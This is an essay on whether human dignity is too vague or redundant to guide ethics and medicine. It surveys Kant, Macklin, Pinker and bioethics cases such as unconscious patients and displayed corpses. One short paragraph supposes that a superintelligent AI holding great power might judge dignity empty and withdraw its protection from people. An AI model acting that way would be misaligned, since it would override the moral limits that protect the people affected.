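# Is human dignity too vague to protect anyone?

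## What is human dignity, and what does it mean to call it vague?

On the usual account, human dignity is a worth or standing that every human being has equally and that limits what anyone may do to them. The term appears in the opening lines of the main human rights treaties, in the German constitution and in many codes of medical ethics, where drafters often give it as the reason people have rights at all. There is much less agreement on what it means. Since the nineteenth century, critics have argued that the word is too loose for this purpose and that more exact principles, such as a patient's right to refuse treatment, would serve it better.

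### From Roman rank to modern constitutions

The word "dignity" is far older than its modern sense of an unearned worth that all persons have. In Latin, *dignitas* meant distinction, and above all the rank that went with high office, such as a consul's. English kept that sense for centuries. Samuel Johnson's dictionary of 1755 gives "rank of elevation", and "dignitary" still implies rank. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Dignity*, the English word and its Latin and French relatives were not consistently used in the modern sense until about 1830 to 1850. The American Declaration of Independence does not mention dignity, and in the French declaration of 1789 the word refers to public office.

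Some historians trace the modern idea of human dignity to Cicero, who wrote of the "superiority and dignity of our nature", which all humans share because they all have reason. In the passage, which Baertschi (2014) quotes at length in *Human Dignity as a Component of a Long-Lasting and Widespread Conceptual Construct*, Cicero was recommending thrift and sobriety over luxury. The philosopher Stephen Darwall objects that this is a standard for people to live up to and gives no one a claim against anyone else. Samuel Pufendorf, a German theorist of natural law, came closer to the modern idea in 1672 by treating dignity as something one person can invoke against another. He wrote that the last and best answer to an arrogant man is "I am not a Dog but a Man as well as yourself".

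The most famous statement of human dignity is Immanuel Kant's, in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Kant divided everything that people value into what has a price and what has a dignity. Something with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, as a coat can be replaced by money or another coat. Something above all price has no equivalent, and Kant called its worth *Würde*, which translators render as "dignity". Dignity therefore differs in kind from even a very high price, which somebody could still pay. *Is Dignity Still Necessary in Health Care?* (Ferdynus, 2024) quotes Kant on what has dignity: "morality, and humanity insofar as it is capable of morality". Because the capacity for morality is enough, Kant held that even a vicious man keeps his dignity as a human being, however unworthy of it he makes himself.

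Kant drew a rule of conduct from this, now known as the humanity formula, which says that we must treat humanity, in ourselves and in everyone else, "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". The word "merely" matters because it allows us to use people as a means in some cases. A bus passenger uses the driver as a means but does no wrong, so long as the passenger also treats the driver as a person with purposes of her own.

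Kant's part in the history is smaller than philosophers tend to assume. The philosopher Remy Debes points out in *A History of Human Dignity* that no professional English translation of the *Groundwork* existed before 1836, and he judges Kant's influence on English-language moral philosophy slight until 1870 or later. Debes also finds that the meaning of the English word was already shifting before Kant wrote. Johnson's dictionary defines dignity as rank, but it defines equality as "the same degree of dignity", which would be odd if only lords had dignity. Kant's contrast between dignity and price also had a medieval forerunner. As Baertschi notes, Thomas Aquinas called dignity the goodness a thing has because of itself, and utility the goodness it has because of something else, though he attributed dignity to angels and contemplation as well as to people.

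Lawmakers were late to adopt the word "dignity". The French decree that abolished slavery in 1848 called slavery an assault on human dignity, and the Mexican constitution of 1917 and the German one of 1919 may have used the word in its modern sense. The turning point came after the Second World War. The preamble to the United Nations' *Universal Declaration of Human Rights* (1948) refers to the "inherent dignity" of "all members of the human family", and Article 1 begins, "All human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights."

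West Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, followed a year later. Its first article opens with the words "Human dignity shall be inviolable", in the English version held by the World Intellectual Property Organization, and then requires all state authority to respect and protect that dignity. Article 2 allows the state to interfere with the rights to life and physical integrity under a law, but Article 1 has no such clause. In 1997 the Council of Europe, an organisation of European states concerned mainly with human rights, opened its *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* for signature in Oviedo. States that join it promise to "protect the dignity and identity of all human beings", and to put the interests of the human being above "the sole interest of society or science".

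None of these texts defines dignity. Theodor Heuss, who helped draft Germany's Basic Law and became the country's first president, acknowledged the omission in a well-known remark, calling dignity a "non-interpreted thesis".

### What a patient can lose and what she keeps

The old sense of the word survives beside the new one, and people in hospitals constantly need both. *Human Dignity and the Seriously Ill Patient* (2008), a cancer patient's essay from the President's Council on Bioethics, lists everyday indignities: flimsy gowns, bedpans, medical students who come in to study the patient, and trolley rides through halls full of visitors. Suppose a porter wheels a woman through such a hall a day after bowel surgery. Her gown will not close, people stare, and she soils herself and starts to cry.

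In one sense she has lost her dignity, because she has lost her composure and her control over how she appears to strangers. This is dignity as conduct, which people have in different degrees and which illness can take away in a minute. Her inherent dignity, the kind a person has whatever their conduct, abilities or treatment, is unchanged, and the staff owe her no less than before. If the porter could have fetched a blanket and did not bother, he wronged her, because she still had the standing that he ignored. Baertschi makes the general point that violating someone's dignity does not remove it, just as stealing your coat does not remove your right to it.

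Defenders of inherent dignity expect more of it than of ordinary values. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Dignity* lists four features that go with the term in international law: every human person has dignity, nobody can lose it or give it up, nobody has to earn or maintain it, and it takes priority when it conflicts with other considerations. Health, wealth and comfort, by contrast, come in degrees and can be traded against other goods. A hospital manager may reasonably accept longer waiting times in return for quieter wards. Dignity has no degrees, so everyone has it equally, and no gain elsewhere is supposed to justify violating it.

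The last feature, inviolability, is the demanding one. It means that nobody may infringe a person's dignity, even for a greater total benefit. If a drug trial on a patient who has refused to take part would save thousands of lives, anyone who decides by aggregation (adding up gains and losses across different people) has a strong reason to go ahead. A person who holds that dignity is inviolable would not weigh the gains against the losses at all, so saving more lives would make no difference.

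The law varies in how far it goes in this direction. The 1997 convention requires consent for research, but it allows research on people who cannot consent and will get no direct benefit if, among other conditions, the risk and burden are minimal and the person does not object. So a treaty with dignity in its full title still allows some people to bear small risks and burdens for the benefit of others. Inherent dignity does not settle the matter by itself either. The Stanford Encyclopedia warns against the common mistake of inferring "inviolable" from "inherent", because someone can believe that nobody can destroy a person's dignity and still accept that people can harm or insult it.

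The promise to cover every human also depends on what gives humans dignity. Philosophers have most often pointed to reason or autonomy, a person's capacity to decide about their own life. Article 1 of the Universal Declaration says that all human beings "are endowed with reason and conscience". Baertschi observes that this is, strictly speaking, false, since some babies are born without the parts of the brain that reasoning requires. A defender of dignity who wants to include those babies needs to base it on something else, or argue that belonging to a kind of being that can reason is enough.

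### Four different complaints

Critics of dignity tend to make several complaints at once. The bioethicist Ruth Macklin, whose 2003 editorial called dignity "a useless concept", described appeals to it as either vague restatements of more precise notions or mere slogans. Her description combines the charges that dignity is vague, that it is redundant, and that it is only a slogan. A fourth charge is that it is ambiguous. These charges need separating because a good answer to one may not answer the others.

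A word is vague when there is no sharp boundary between the cases it covers and those it does not. Some heads are clearly bald and some clearly are not, for example, but no particular hair marks the change. Dignity is vague about both who has it and what violates it. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997) calls dignity "the essential value to be upheld" and records a generally accepted principle that people must respect it "as soon as life began", but does not say when life begins. It also leaves the definition of "everyone" to each country's domestic law, because the member states could not agree on one. An embryo might therefore count as someone in one signatory state and not in another. As for what violates dignity, one student watching an intimate examination seems acceptable if the patient agrees, and a crowd of thirty wandering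 in and out does not, but nobody could name the number at which it becomes a violation.

Defenders of a vague concept can reply that its clear cases are clear enough, and that a legislature or a hospital can draw a line through the rest. We can know that torture violates dignity without having a theory of the embryo. The President's Council essay adds that justice, fairness and rights are also imprecise, and that scholars argue endlessly over autonomy, which critics offer as the better term. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks vagueness alone disqualifies a concept. It leaves open whether dignity has unusually many unclear cases, and whether those are the cases where people most need protection.

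A word is ambiguous, rather than vague, when it has several distinct meanings, as "bank" does with money and rivers. Each meaning may be precise. The Stanford Encyclopedia sorts the uses of "dignity" into four families: poise, integrity, social rank, and the equal worth of all humans. An argument goes wrong when it shifts from one of these meanings to another. Baertschi finds this error in an argument about euthanasia. Two writers had argued that people with severe dementia cannot lose their dignity, so loss of dignity can be no reason for ending their lives. Baertschi replies that such people cannot lose *human* dignity but may well lose a more personal kind, and that this could be the loss that someone who asks for euthanasia has in mind.

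Even the Universal Declaration uses "dignity" in more than one sense. In Article 1 everyone has dignity from birth, while Article 23 calls for pay that secures "an existence worthy of human dignity", which many workers plainly do not have. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron thinks this need not be a confusion, because people can use the same word to state a rank that everyone holds and to demand that others recognise it. His reply may not work for Article 23, but it is the right type of reply, because answering a charge of ambiguity means separating the meanings and saying which one is intended. Drawing a sharper boundary around "dignity" would not help, because the word would still have several meanings, each with its own boundary to draw.

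Critics who call dignity redundant accept that it means something but argue that other terms already cover it. The philosopher Michael Rosen asks what would be lost if Article 1 declared human beings free and equal in rights and left out dignity. In medicine the rival terms are usually autonomy and respect for persons, the principle that requires consent, confidentiality, and protection for those who cannot decide for themselves. Showing that dignity has a clear meaning does not answer these critics, because a clear word can still be redundant. A defender has to produce a case in which everyone has satisfied the rival principle and something is still wrong, and then show that dignity explains what is wrong. If dignity means the same as autonomy, however, it has as much meaning as autonomy does, so critics cannot call the same use of the word both redundant and meaningless.

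Finally, some critics call dignity a slogan, meaning that people invoke it in place of an argument and can use it to support whatever they already believe. Suppose a committee declares that human cloning is contrary to human dignity and gives no reasons. Readers may know exactly which sense of dignity the committee means, and may accept that no other word would do, but they still don't know why cloning violates dignity or whose dignity is at stake.

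The earliest well-known version of this complaint is Arthur Schopenhauer's. In an 1840 essay on the basis of morality, he called human dignity "the shibboleth of all the perplexed and empty-headed moralists" (a shibboleth is a password by which members of a group recognize one another). He thought moralists after Kant used the phrase to hide their lack of a foundation for ethics, and that readers accepted it because they enjoyed being told they had dignity. Bernard Mandeville had already suspected flattery in *The Fable of the Bees* (1714), where he wrote that politicians praised the dignity of human nature to make people ashamed of their appetites.

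Schopenhauer had a logical objection as well. He argued that all value is an estimate of one thing against another, so a value beyond comparison is as unthinkable as a highest number. This objection is weaker than his charge that dignity is a slogan. It succeeds only if every kind of worth is a position on a scale, which Kant denied when he set dignity apart from price. A defender can read Kant's claim as a ban on certain exchanges, which involves no contradiction. Schopenhauer can still fairly ask why anyone should accept the ban. To answer that question and the slogan charge, a defender has to supply the missing argument, with premises that an opponent could examine and some conclusions that the defender would rather not have reached.

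Some people think the demand for an argument doesn't deserve to be met. In his Fourth of July speech of 1852, Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, refused to argue for the equal humanity of enslaved people. "At a time like this," he said, "scorching irony, not convincing argument, is needed." He was speaking to people who already professed the ideal and could feel shame at betraying it.

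A concept like dignity protects people only to the extent that those in power find it convincing. A superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds humans in nearly all reasoning, including about ethics, might hold a great deal of power. It would also know every objection to dignity at least as well as Schopenhauer did. If it judged the concept empty, people who relied on dignity alone for protection would need other grounds for it.

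## Does dignity add anything to autonomy and respect for persons?

Ruth Macklin made the best-known case for dropping the concept of dignity from medical ethics in a two-page editorial in the *British Medical Journal* in December 2003. She went through prominent uses of the word in the field and asked what each one meant. Usually she found either that a more exact principle already covered the point or that the writer had given the word no definite meaning. She was arguing only against the concept's use in medical ethics, and never suggested that doctors may humiliate their patients.

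### What Macklin argued

She began with human rights documents. Most of them hardly touch on medicine, so she looked at the main exception, the European convention of 1997. She read "dignity" there as meaning nothing beyond what respect for persons already requires of doctors and researchers: to get voluntary, informed consent, keep confidences, and avoid "discriminatory and abusive practices".

She next discussed dying. In the 1970s many Americans feared that machines would keep them alive longer than they wanted. California's Natural Death Act of 1976 was the first law to recognise advance directives (written instructions about future treatment). It let adults refuse life support in terminal illness, and cited the dignity and privacy of patients as the reason. Macklin took dignity in this law to mean only respect for autonomy.

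Macklin also considered medical students who practise procedures on patients who have just died. Some people had objected that this violates the dignity of the dead. She replied that a corpse is no longer a person, so the objection cannot be about its autonomy. She thought any reason for concern lay in how the relatives would feel if they found out, which is a matter of respect for living people.

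Macklin was harsher about cloning. The President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush, had titled its 2002 report *Human Cloning and Human Dignity*. She found no way to tell from the report when an act violates dignity, and she called the concept, used in this way, "hopelessly vague". She accepted that there are good reasons to prohibit or discourage cloning babies, but thought the Council had used dignity as a mere slogan.

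Macklin preferred a British report of the same year, from the Nuffield Council on Bioethics. Davis (2008) recounts in *Human Dignity and Respect for Persons* that the report connected dignity with being a person whose "actions, thoughts and concerns are worthy of intrinsic respect" because that person has chosen and organised them from an individual point of view. This gave dignity a definite meaning, but Macklin responded that it is the meaning of autonomy. Davis calls her praise for the definition "a Trojan horse" for the charge that dignity is redundant.

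Macklin concluded that medical ethics can eliminate the concept of dignity "without any loss of content". The psychologist Steven Pinker later agreed with her in *The Stupidity of Dignity*, published in The New Republic.

### Striking the word out

Her conclusion suggests testing whether a sentence that appeals to dignity still forbids the same acts, for the same reason, when "autonomy" or "respect for persons" replaces "dignity". The reason matters too. A law against damaging property would forbid a stranger from torturing a farmer's cow, but only for the farmer's sake, so the stranger could go ahead if the farmer agreed.

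Macklin's best examples lose nothing when "autonomy" replaces "dignity". California's law, for instance, would still give the same power to the same patients. The history of medical research also supports her, because several of its worst scandals were failures of consent. Davis describes how researchers at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in New York injected live cancer cells into patients without telling them. In the Tuskegee study, which ran for forty years from 1932, the US Public Health Service told 399 Black men with syphilis that it was investigating "bad blood", and withheld penicillin from them after it had become the established cure. A strict rule of informed consent would have stopped both studies without any appeal to dignity.

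Requiring consent gives less protection to the children of Willowbrook, a state institution in New York where researchers deliberately infected children with hepatitis. The parents had agreed, but Willowbrook was closed to new admissions outside the study at the time, so parents who wanted a place had little choice. To protect these children, we need respect for persons as the 1979 Belmont Report defines it. The report, written by a national commission that Congress set up after the Tuskegee revelations, divides the principle into a duty to treat people as autonomous agents and a duty to protect those whose autonomy is diminished. Davis objects that Macklin seems to treat respect for persons and respect for autonomy as the same principle, although respect for persons in the Belmont Report requires more than respect for autonomy.

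The European convention is a harder case for Macklin than she allowed. It forbids financial gain from the human body and its parts, so a healthy, well-informed adult may not sell a kidney, even willingly and under no pressure. Macklin could call the trade an abusive practice, but she would then have to explain what makes it abusive when the seller has consented.

Baertschi makes the general point with a more extreme example. He argues that autonomy can replace dignity only if respecting the intrinsic value of persons is the same as respecting their autonomy. In that case, voluntary slavery would not in itself infringe anyone's dignity, and he thinks only some libertarians would accept this. A defender of autonomy can reply, as John Stuart Mill did, that a person who sells himself into slavery gives up the freedom that the principle protects, which weakens the example. But that reply doesn't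 cover dire poverty, which Baertschi also mentions. He suggests that adding a list of basic rights to autonomy would satisfy liberals and probably most jurists.

The cloning report shows a limit of the test. One sentence in it describes a child conceived in the ordinary way as its parents' equal in dignity. Replacing "dignity" with "autonomy" would make the sentence false, since no newborn is its parents' equal in autonomy. But a word can resist replacement because it means something no other term captures or because it means very little, and Macklin charged that "dignity" meant very little in discussions of cloning. Unless we can say what meaning the replacement loses, its failure doesn't show that dignity adds anything.

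Her reading of the right to die is also incomplete. *The Concept of Dignity and Its Use in End-of-Life Debates*, a comparison of England and France, finds that "dignity" is used in these debates to mean both respect for autonomy and respect for humanity. The second meaning is inherent dignity as Kant understood it, and "autonomy" is a poor substitute when a speaker means that, whether or not the speaker's argument is sound.

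### Patients who have agreed to everything

Some of the doctors, nurses and patients who wrote to the *British Medical Journal* thought that counterexamples to Macklin's view occur in hospitals every day. One correspondent, Miles Bore, imagined a patient who agrees to a procedure, understands it, benefits from it and has her records kept confidential. He wrote that such patients "might still incur and feel a loss of dignity". The cancer patient's essay for the President's Council on Bioethics, which quotes him, adds that appeals to autonomy can make matters worse. A doctor who tells a frightened patient to decide for herself whether her symptoms call for a hospital bed defers to her autonomy but leaves her alone with a question she cannot answer.

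The philosopher Linda Barclay puts more emphasis on rank. According to a summary on the news site BioEdge, she argues that staff often treat patients as social inferiors, and she cites research which found that sick, homeless and poor people met "rudeness, indifference, condescension" in daily exchanges. A receptionist who sneers at a homeless man treats him as an inferior without overriding any choice of his.

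Macklin could reply that medical ethics has other principles besides respect for persons, and that beneficence, the duty to do good and avoid harm, already counts against leaving a frightened patient to decide alone or sneering at a sick man. She could also say that not every felt loss of dignity is a wrong. Jonathan Mann, a doctor who tried to classify such losses, included rape and a slap in the face but also, as *A human right to assisted dying?* reports, the embarrassment of applauding at the wrong moment in a concert. The person who claps too early has lost some dignity as conduct, but nobody has wronged him, so no principle of medical ethics needs to mention the loss.

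The second reply works for the concert case but not for the receptionist case. The beneficence reply is better, but it makes the man's distress the reason the sneer is wrong. If he is too drunk or too used to contempt to mind, he is less distressed, yet the sneer seems no more acceptable.

In *Dignity: not such a useless concept*, Suzy Killmister (2010) grants Macklin that one use of dignity largely comes down to autonomy. But another use concerns humiliation and the standards by which people try to live, and autonomy does not cover it. A woman who has dressed modestly all her life may consent to surgery and still be wronged when an orderly leaves her half naked in a corridor. On this account, though, dignity belongs only to those who can hold standards of their own. Killmister does not deny that infants matter morally, but she thinks "dignity" is the wrong word for what we owe them, and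 the same would seem to hold for a patient who will never be conscious again.

### The unconscious patient

Suppose a man has been permanently unconscious for three years. One night two staff members draw a moustache on his face, put a paper hat on him and take turns impersonating him for their colleagues. They clean him up before morning. Nobody takes a photograph, his family never hears of it, and his treatment continues as before.

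Autonomy forbids this mockery more often than one might expect, because a person's past wishes can still count. If the man would have hated the idea, the staff have acted against his will, just as if they had ignored his advance directive. But if he had no views on the matter, or was a joker who once told his friends to do whatever they liked to him, autonomy would permit the performance or even count in its favour. Helen Watt (2020), in *The Dignity of Human Life*, holds that an indignity is still an indignity even if the person agreed to it in advance. Her examples are people who volunteer their living, unconscious bodies for surrogate pregnancy or for surgeons to practise amputations on. Many readers will disagree with her about these volunteers, who might be acting generously. The mockery is a better example for her view because it serves no good purpose.

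The Belmont version of respect for persons seems more promising, since it entitles people who cannot decide for themselves to protection. But it is unclear what the staff must protect this man from. The Belmont Report ties the degree of protection to the risks and benefits of the research, and here there is no risk of pain, injury or distress. The principle therefore forbids the moustache only if "protection" also means that nobody may treat him as a toy, and in that case it includes the idea that Macklin wanted to remove.

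Someone who wants to do without dignity can appeal to consequences instead. Staff who mock one patient may become careless with others, secrets leak, and patients would trust a hospital less if they knew that this happened at night. These are good reasons for a strict rule, but a nurse who walked in and told the staff to stop would probably be thinking that they were wronging the patient, not that word might get out. A sceptic can answer that her reaction is a habit from dealing with conscious patients, and that it doesn't apply here because this patient can't mind. That answer is consistent, but anyone who gives it accepts that "dignity" has some content of its own and is arguing that we would be better off without it.

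Charles Foster (2013), in *Human dignity in bioethics and law*, uses the case of a woman in a permanent vegetative state to argue that only the language of dignity can name the wrong of treating her with contempt. "Only" is too strong, because "degrading" and "contemptuous" also describe that treatment. But these words raise the question of what she still has that makes contempt for her wrong, and "autonomy" does not answer it.

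The same problem arises for patients who have never had wishes of their own. *Dignity as recognition respect* discusses Charlie Gard, Alfie Evans and Isaiah Haastrup, three gravely ill infants whose parents went to court in Britain to keep them on life support. In such cases, the court has no earlier choice to honour. The article extends dignity to people who are not agents, against both Macklin and Killmister. Judges usually ask what is in the child's best interests, and this standard is a serious rival to dignity. It works less well for a child who feels nothing, because it is hard to say what would be better or worse for that child.

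### The body on display

Macklin says that for the dead we should consider the relatives, but some people die without any. In Foster's other example, somebody uses a dead person's head as a football. If the head came from an unclaimed body and the players keep quiet, there are no relatives to upset.

McGuinness and Brazier, in *Respecting the Living Means Respecting the Dead Too*, fill much of the gap. They think it doesn't matter whether the dead have interests, because living people have interests in what will happen to their own bodies, and the wishes of relatives count as well. On this view, the football players wrong the person who once lived by ignoring something he very probably cared about. Where nobody knows what he wanted, decent treatment is a sensible guess, and a general rule requiring it also reassures everyone who may die alone.

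Public exhibitions are a harder test of this. In the late twentieth century, anatomists learned to preserve bodies by plastination, which replaces their water and fat with plastic. Champney (2018) notes in *BODIES R US* that plastinated tissue lasts indefinitely, is easier to commodify, and has expanded the market for commercial anatomy shows. Suppose a promoter poses a plastinated man at a card table and sells tickets. Autonomy explains why this is wrong if the man never agreed, but it gives no grounds for objecting if he signed a consent form while he was alive and his children are proud of him.

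Visitors will disagree about whether anything is wrong in that second version. Some will feel that a human body should not be a paying attraction whatever its owner signed, and others will see a donor who wanted to teach anatomy. Defenders of dignity also have to explain why a person's standing extends to their remains, since inherent dignity belongs to human beings and a corpse is what remains of one. Perhaps it extends because we cannot mock someone's body without expressing contempt for the person whose body it was. That may be right, but it takes an extra step, just as the appeal to past wishes does. The case of the unconscious man needs no such step because he is still a living human being, so it is better evidence against Macklin than the corpse is.

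### Hofmann's review of the debate

In *The death of dignity is greatly exaggerated*, the Norwegian ethicist Bjørn Hofmann (2020) reviewed the responses to Macklin's editorial and the debate that followed. He found that some commentators had attacked a misreading of her claim, while others made a forceful case that dignity has functions beyond respect for persons and their autonomy.

Several of the early letters miss Macklin's point that dignity is redundant. One correspondent wrote, "I can't define dignity, but I know it when I see it", which answers the charge of vagueness but not redundancy. Hilda Bastian suggested retiring the notion once illness and medical procedures no longer involve any indignity. But Macklin could condemn every indignity on Bastian's list and still say that another principle already covers it. Macklin had also asked why so many reports use the word as if it meant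 something more, and Ann Gallagher replied that it does mean something more. That may well be true, but it needs a supporting example.

The replies that Hofmann finds persuasive treat dignity as a generic concept, broader than respect for persons or autonomy. "Injury" is also generic. The word adds nothing to a surgeon's diagnosis of a broken wrist, but a law on compensation for workplace accidents needs it because no list of specific injuries will be complete. Hofmann says that dignity likewise has a wide range of protective functions, as well as reciprocal, relational and social aspects. He also describes it as more "norm-formative" than rival concepts, which suggests that people use it to shape new rules as well as to apply old ones. On this view, its vagueness is partly an advantage, since a precisely defined word could not cover an abuse that nobody had foreseen.

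This is a good reply to the claim that medical ethics can do without the word "dignity". It is weaker against the claim that dignity adds nothing in a particular case, because a more specific term may well be available once we know the facts, as "broken wrist" was for the surgeon. A word general enough to cover unforeseen abuses can also cover things that are not abuses. Hofmann's final, modest claim is that dignity is as useful in ethics as respect for persons or respect for autonomy, and that people also use those terms vaguely and as slogans. If he is right, Macklin has no special reason to single out dignity, though a stricter critic could ask for all three terms to be made more precise.

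### Why should anyone respect persons?

Another complaint is that "respect for persons", the principle Macklin wanted to keep, tells a doctor to respect people without saying what about them calls for respect. *Is human dignity the ground of human rights* asks why one person's interests should count for anyone else, and considers dignity as the name for the value that would answer this question. Some international agreements give dignity this role. The Helsinki Accords of 1975, for instance, say that human rights "derive from the inherent dignity of the human person". If dignity justifies respect for persons, someone who keeps that principle but drops dignity no longer has a justification for it.

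The philosopher Russell Blackford thinks dignity only appears to justify respect for people. Saying that we must respect people because they have dignity, he argues, is like saying that oil burns because it is flammable. Just as we need chemistry to explain why oil burns, he thinks we need to identify the personal and social characteristics that lead us to respond to other humans with respect.

Blackford is right that the word alone explains little, but calling oil "flammable" does place part of the cause in the oil and not only in the match. Similarly, saying that a person has dignity places the reason for respect in the person. This rules out the view that we should respect people only because doing so makes a society more peaceful or productive. The unconscious man's protection depends on which features of a person matter, and the word "dignity" doesn't specify them. If they are reason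 or self-awareness, he no longer has them.

Davis's history shows that "respect for persons" has the same uncertainty. While the Belmont commissioners were working, the theologian Paul Ramsey counted every human being as a person, whatever their abilities, and thought that respecting people included caring for them and tending to their needs. Another theologian, Joseph Fletcher, reserved the term "person" for humans above certain thresholds of intelligence, self-awareness and brain function. The commission used the term as inclusively as Ramsey did. Davis argues that medical ethics has since shifted from respecting persons to respecting their autonomy, and that respect has narrowed to not interfering with their choices.

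How far Macklin is right therefore depends on which of these principles she means. If respect for persons means respect for autonomy, she is right about advance directives, confidentiality and most research on competent adults, and probably about most treatment of the dead, but wrong about the receptionist's sneer and the unconscious man. *Bioethics and Human Dignity* reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument, finding that her criticism fits much European and international usage but not dignity as such.

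If respect for persons means what Ramsey meant, it covers nearly all of these cases, and hospitals could delete "dignity" from their codes. But Ramsey's principle includes the claim that every human being has a worth that does not depend on abilities, which is what defenders mean by inherent dignity. Baertschi similarly treats "dignity" as a synonym for "intrinsic value" and says that we could use the second phrase instead. On this reading, Macklin has shown that we can do without the word, though we would still be relying on the idea.

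The choice of name could still matter in practice. If Davis is right, staff at a hospital that replaced "dignity" with "respect for persons" in its code in 2003 would already have learned to think of "respect" as a matter of consent and privacy. The two people with the paper hat could have read the new code and concluded that it didn't apply to them.

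## Can dignity be used to support opposite conclusions?

The President's Council on Bioethics wrote about dignity so often that people repeatedly asked it to explain the term. It responded with *Human Dignity and Bioethics* (2008), a collection of 28 essays and commentaries addressed to President Bush. In the volume's introduction, *Bioethics and the Question of Human Dignity*, Adam Schulman asks whether dignity might be "a mere slogan that camouflages unconvincing arguments and unarticulated biases". He then describes three cases that make this suspicion reasonable.

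Schulman describes a man with early Alzheimer's disease who thinks about giving up his heart medicine, because he would rather die of heart disease than live through years of dementia. Some people would say that he may stop, since this would be a more dignified way to die. Others would say that he may not, because hastening his death is incompatible with the equal dignity of all human life. Still others would say that respecting his dignity means leaving the choice to him. Schulman finds the same pattern when doctors must decide how hard to try to save a very premature baby who is likely to have severe mental disabilities, and when people who have seen something horrifying could take a drug to dull the memory. The advice to respect dignity does not help a doctor decide what to do in these cases.

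Two years earlier, in *The Vacuous Concept of Dignity*, the law professors Mirko Bagaric and James Allan had drawn a general conclusion from disagreements like these. They made the slogan charge, arguing that the concept has no limits and so cannot justify any narrower right or interest, and that judges, legislators and academics turn to it when they have run out of reasons. *Is human dignity the ground of human rights* describes the same sceptical view: people can appeal to dignity to support any claim about human rights, and they routinely do so on opposite sides, for example over euthanasia.

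### Pinker's three objections

The best-known attack on the Council's volume is Steven Pinker's May 2008 essay in The New Republic. Much of it is about the Council, which Pinker thought served religious conservatives who wanted to hold back medical research. But he accepted that people's motives for defending an argument do not show whether it is valid, and he also criticised the concept of dignity directly.

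He first listed contradictions between the contributors. He had read in the volume both that slavery is wrong because it takes away a person's dignity and that nothing done to a person, including enslaving him, can take it away. He had also read both that only some people achieve dignity, through effort and character, and that everyone has it in full, "no matter how lazy, evil, or mentally impaired".

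Pinker thought three features of dignity would keep the concept a mess. First, it is relative, since what counts as dignified varies with the time, the place and the observer. Victorians went hiking in starched collars, and Leon Kass, the Council's first chairman, had written that licking an ice cream cone in public is shameful, but Pinker saw nothing shameful in it. Second, it is fungible, meaning that people trade it for other things. We give up some dignity whenever we climb out of a small car, let a security guard search us or have a colonoscopy, and we usually think the trade is worth it. Third, it can be harmful. Dictators use medals and parades to command respect, and governments and religious authorities have punished people for offending the dignity of a leader or a creed. One of his examples was a British teacher in Sudan who faced flogging because her class had named a teddy bear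 Mohammed.

Pinker did leave dignity a limited role. He saw it as a phenomenon of perception. Converging lines in a drawing make us see depth. Similarly, composure, cleanliness, maturity and control of the body make us see worth in another person and want to respect them. People want to be seen as dignified, so he thought hospitals should avoid humiliating patients when they can, but he considered this just another application of autonomy. He also thought that taking away the outward signs of dignity can make onlookers crueller, citing the armbands that Nazi Germany forced on Jews and the grotesque haircuts forced on dissidents in China's Cultural Revolution.

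Pinker's experimental evidence for this last point was the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, in which student volunteers played guards and prisoners in a mock jail. He wrote that the guards "spontaneously began to brutalize" prisoners who wore smocks and had numbers instead of names. Later work has discredited the experiment. The French researcher Thibault Le Texier, who studied its archives, reported in 2019 that the organisers had told the guards what results they hoped for and how to treat the prisoners. The guards' cruelty was therefore not spontaneous, and it is weak evidence about the effect of smocks and numbers. Pinker's historical examples don't depend on the experiment, though the authorities there were already encouraging people to despise the victims.

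### Embarrassment and worth

The most important reply came from the Catholic magazine Commonweal, which accused Pinker of equivocating. It agreed that climbing out of a small car is undignified, but argued that people who speak of human dignity usually mean something everyone has in every condition, not decorum or the avoidance of embarrassment. The Council's main claims were about this inherent dignity, whereas Pinker's examples are about dignity as conduct. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who also wrote an essay for the volume, had made much the same distinction.

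This distinction answers much of Pinker's case. A patient who agrees to a colonoscopy trades some composure for her health, but she does not become worth less than the doctor, so the example doesn't show that anyone can trade inherent dignity. Changing fashions in collars don't show that inherent dignity is relative either. Most of the contradictions also disappear, because the dignity that only some people achieve is dignity as conduct or excellence, while the dignity that lazy people have in full is inherent. A defender of dignity can say that slavery violates a person's inherent dignity without removing it. Contributors who wrote that slavery takes dignity away were either careless or describing how slaves had to live.

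Pinker's own theory also depends on something like inherent dignity. He warned of "dignity illusions", in which we are impressed by a dictator who has no merit or fail to see the merit of a refugee who has lost every outward sign of dignity. Calling the second case an illusion implies that onlookers are wrong about the refugee, so something about her must call for respect whether or not they perceive it. Pinker called this "respect for the person". Even a sympathetic post on the economics site Econlib (2008) described respecting people's rights as a necessary part of treating them with dignity.

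Other replies corrected particular claims. Larry Arnhart, a critic of Kass, agreed with Pinker about Kass's remarks on ice cream. But in *The Stupidity of Steven Pinker* (2008), he pointed out that Pinker had cited Kass as resting morality on the Bible alone, although Kass wrote in the same essay that the truth of the passage in question "does not rest on biblical authority".

Paul Griffiths, a Catholic theologian, conceded more in First Things' *The Very Autonomous Steven Pinker*. He wrote that Pinker was largely right about how much accounts of dignity vary, including accounts of human dignity. Some thinkers trace it to the image of God and others to reason. But he argued that autonomy is at least as opaque, since what people mean by it also depends on what they think human beings are. A Freudian and a Marxist who both appeal to autonomy will want different things. Griffiths also thought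 the choice of word matters in practice, because people who talk about autonomy tend to support abortion and assisted dying, while people who talk about dignity tend to oppose them. If that were true, it would count heavily against Bagaric and Allan, since a word that can support anything should not favour one side. It is probably true of abortion but plainly false of assisted dying, where some of the most prominent appeals to dignity come from people who want it legalised.

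The harmfulness objection also holds in part. Most of Pinker's examples concern the dignity of leaders and creeds, which nobody on the Council was defending. But he also complained that the concept lets third parties "pass judgment on actions that are knowingly and willingly chosen", and inherent dignity can let them do this as much as any other kind.

### Two sides of assisted dying

In *Undignified Arguments* (2016), Søren Holm finds the revival of dignity puzzling. American and British philosophers had argued for years that the concept was useless, and had largely driven it out of academic bioethics in English. It then became popular again in debates about whether doctors may help patients to die, among liberals who wanted to legalise the practice. One British campaign group is called Dignity in Dying, and the Swiss organisation that helps people end their lives is called Dignitas.

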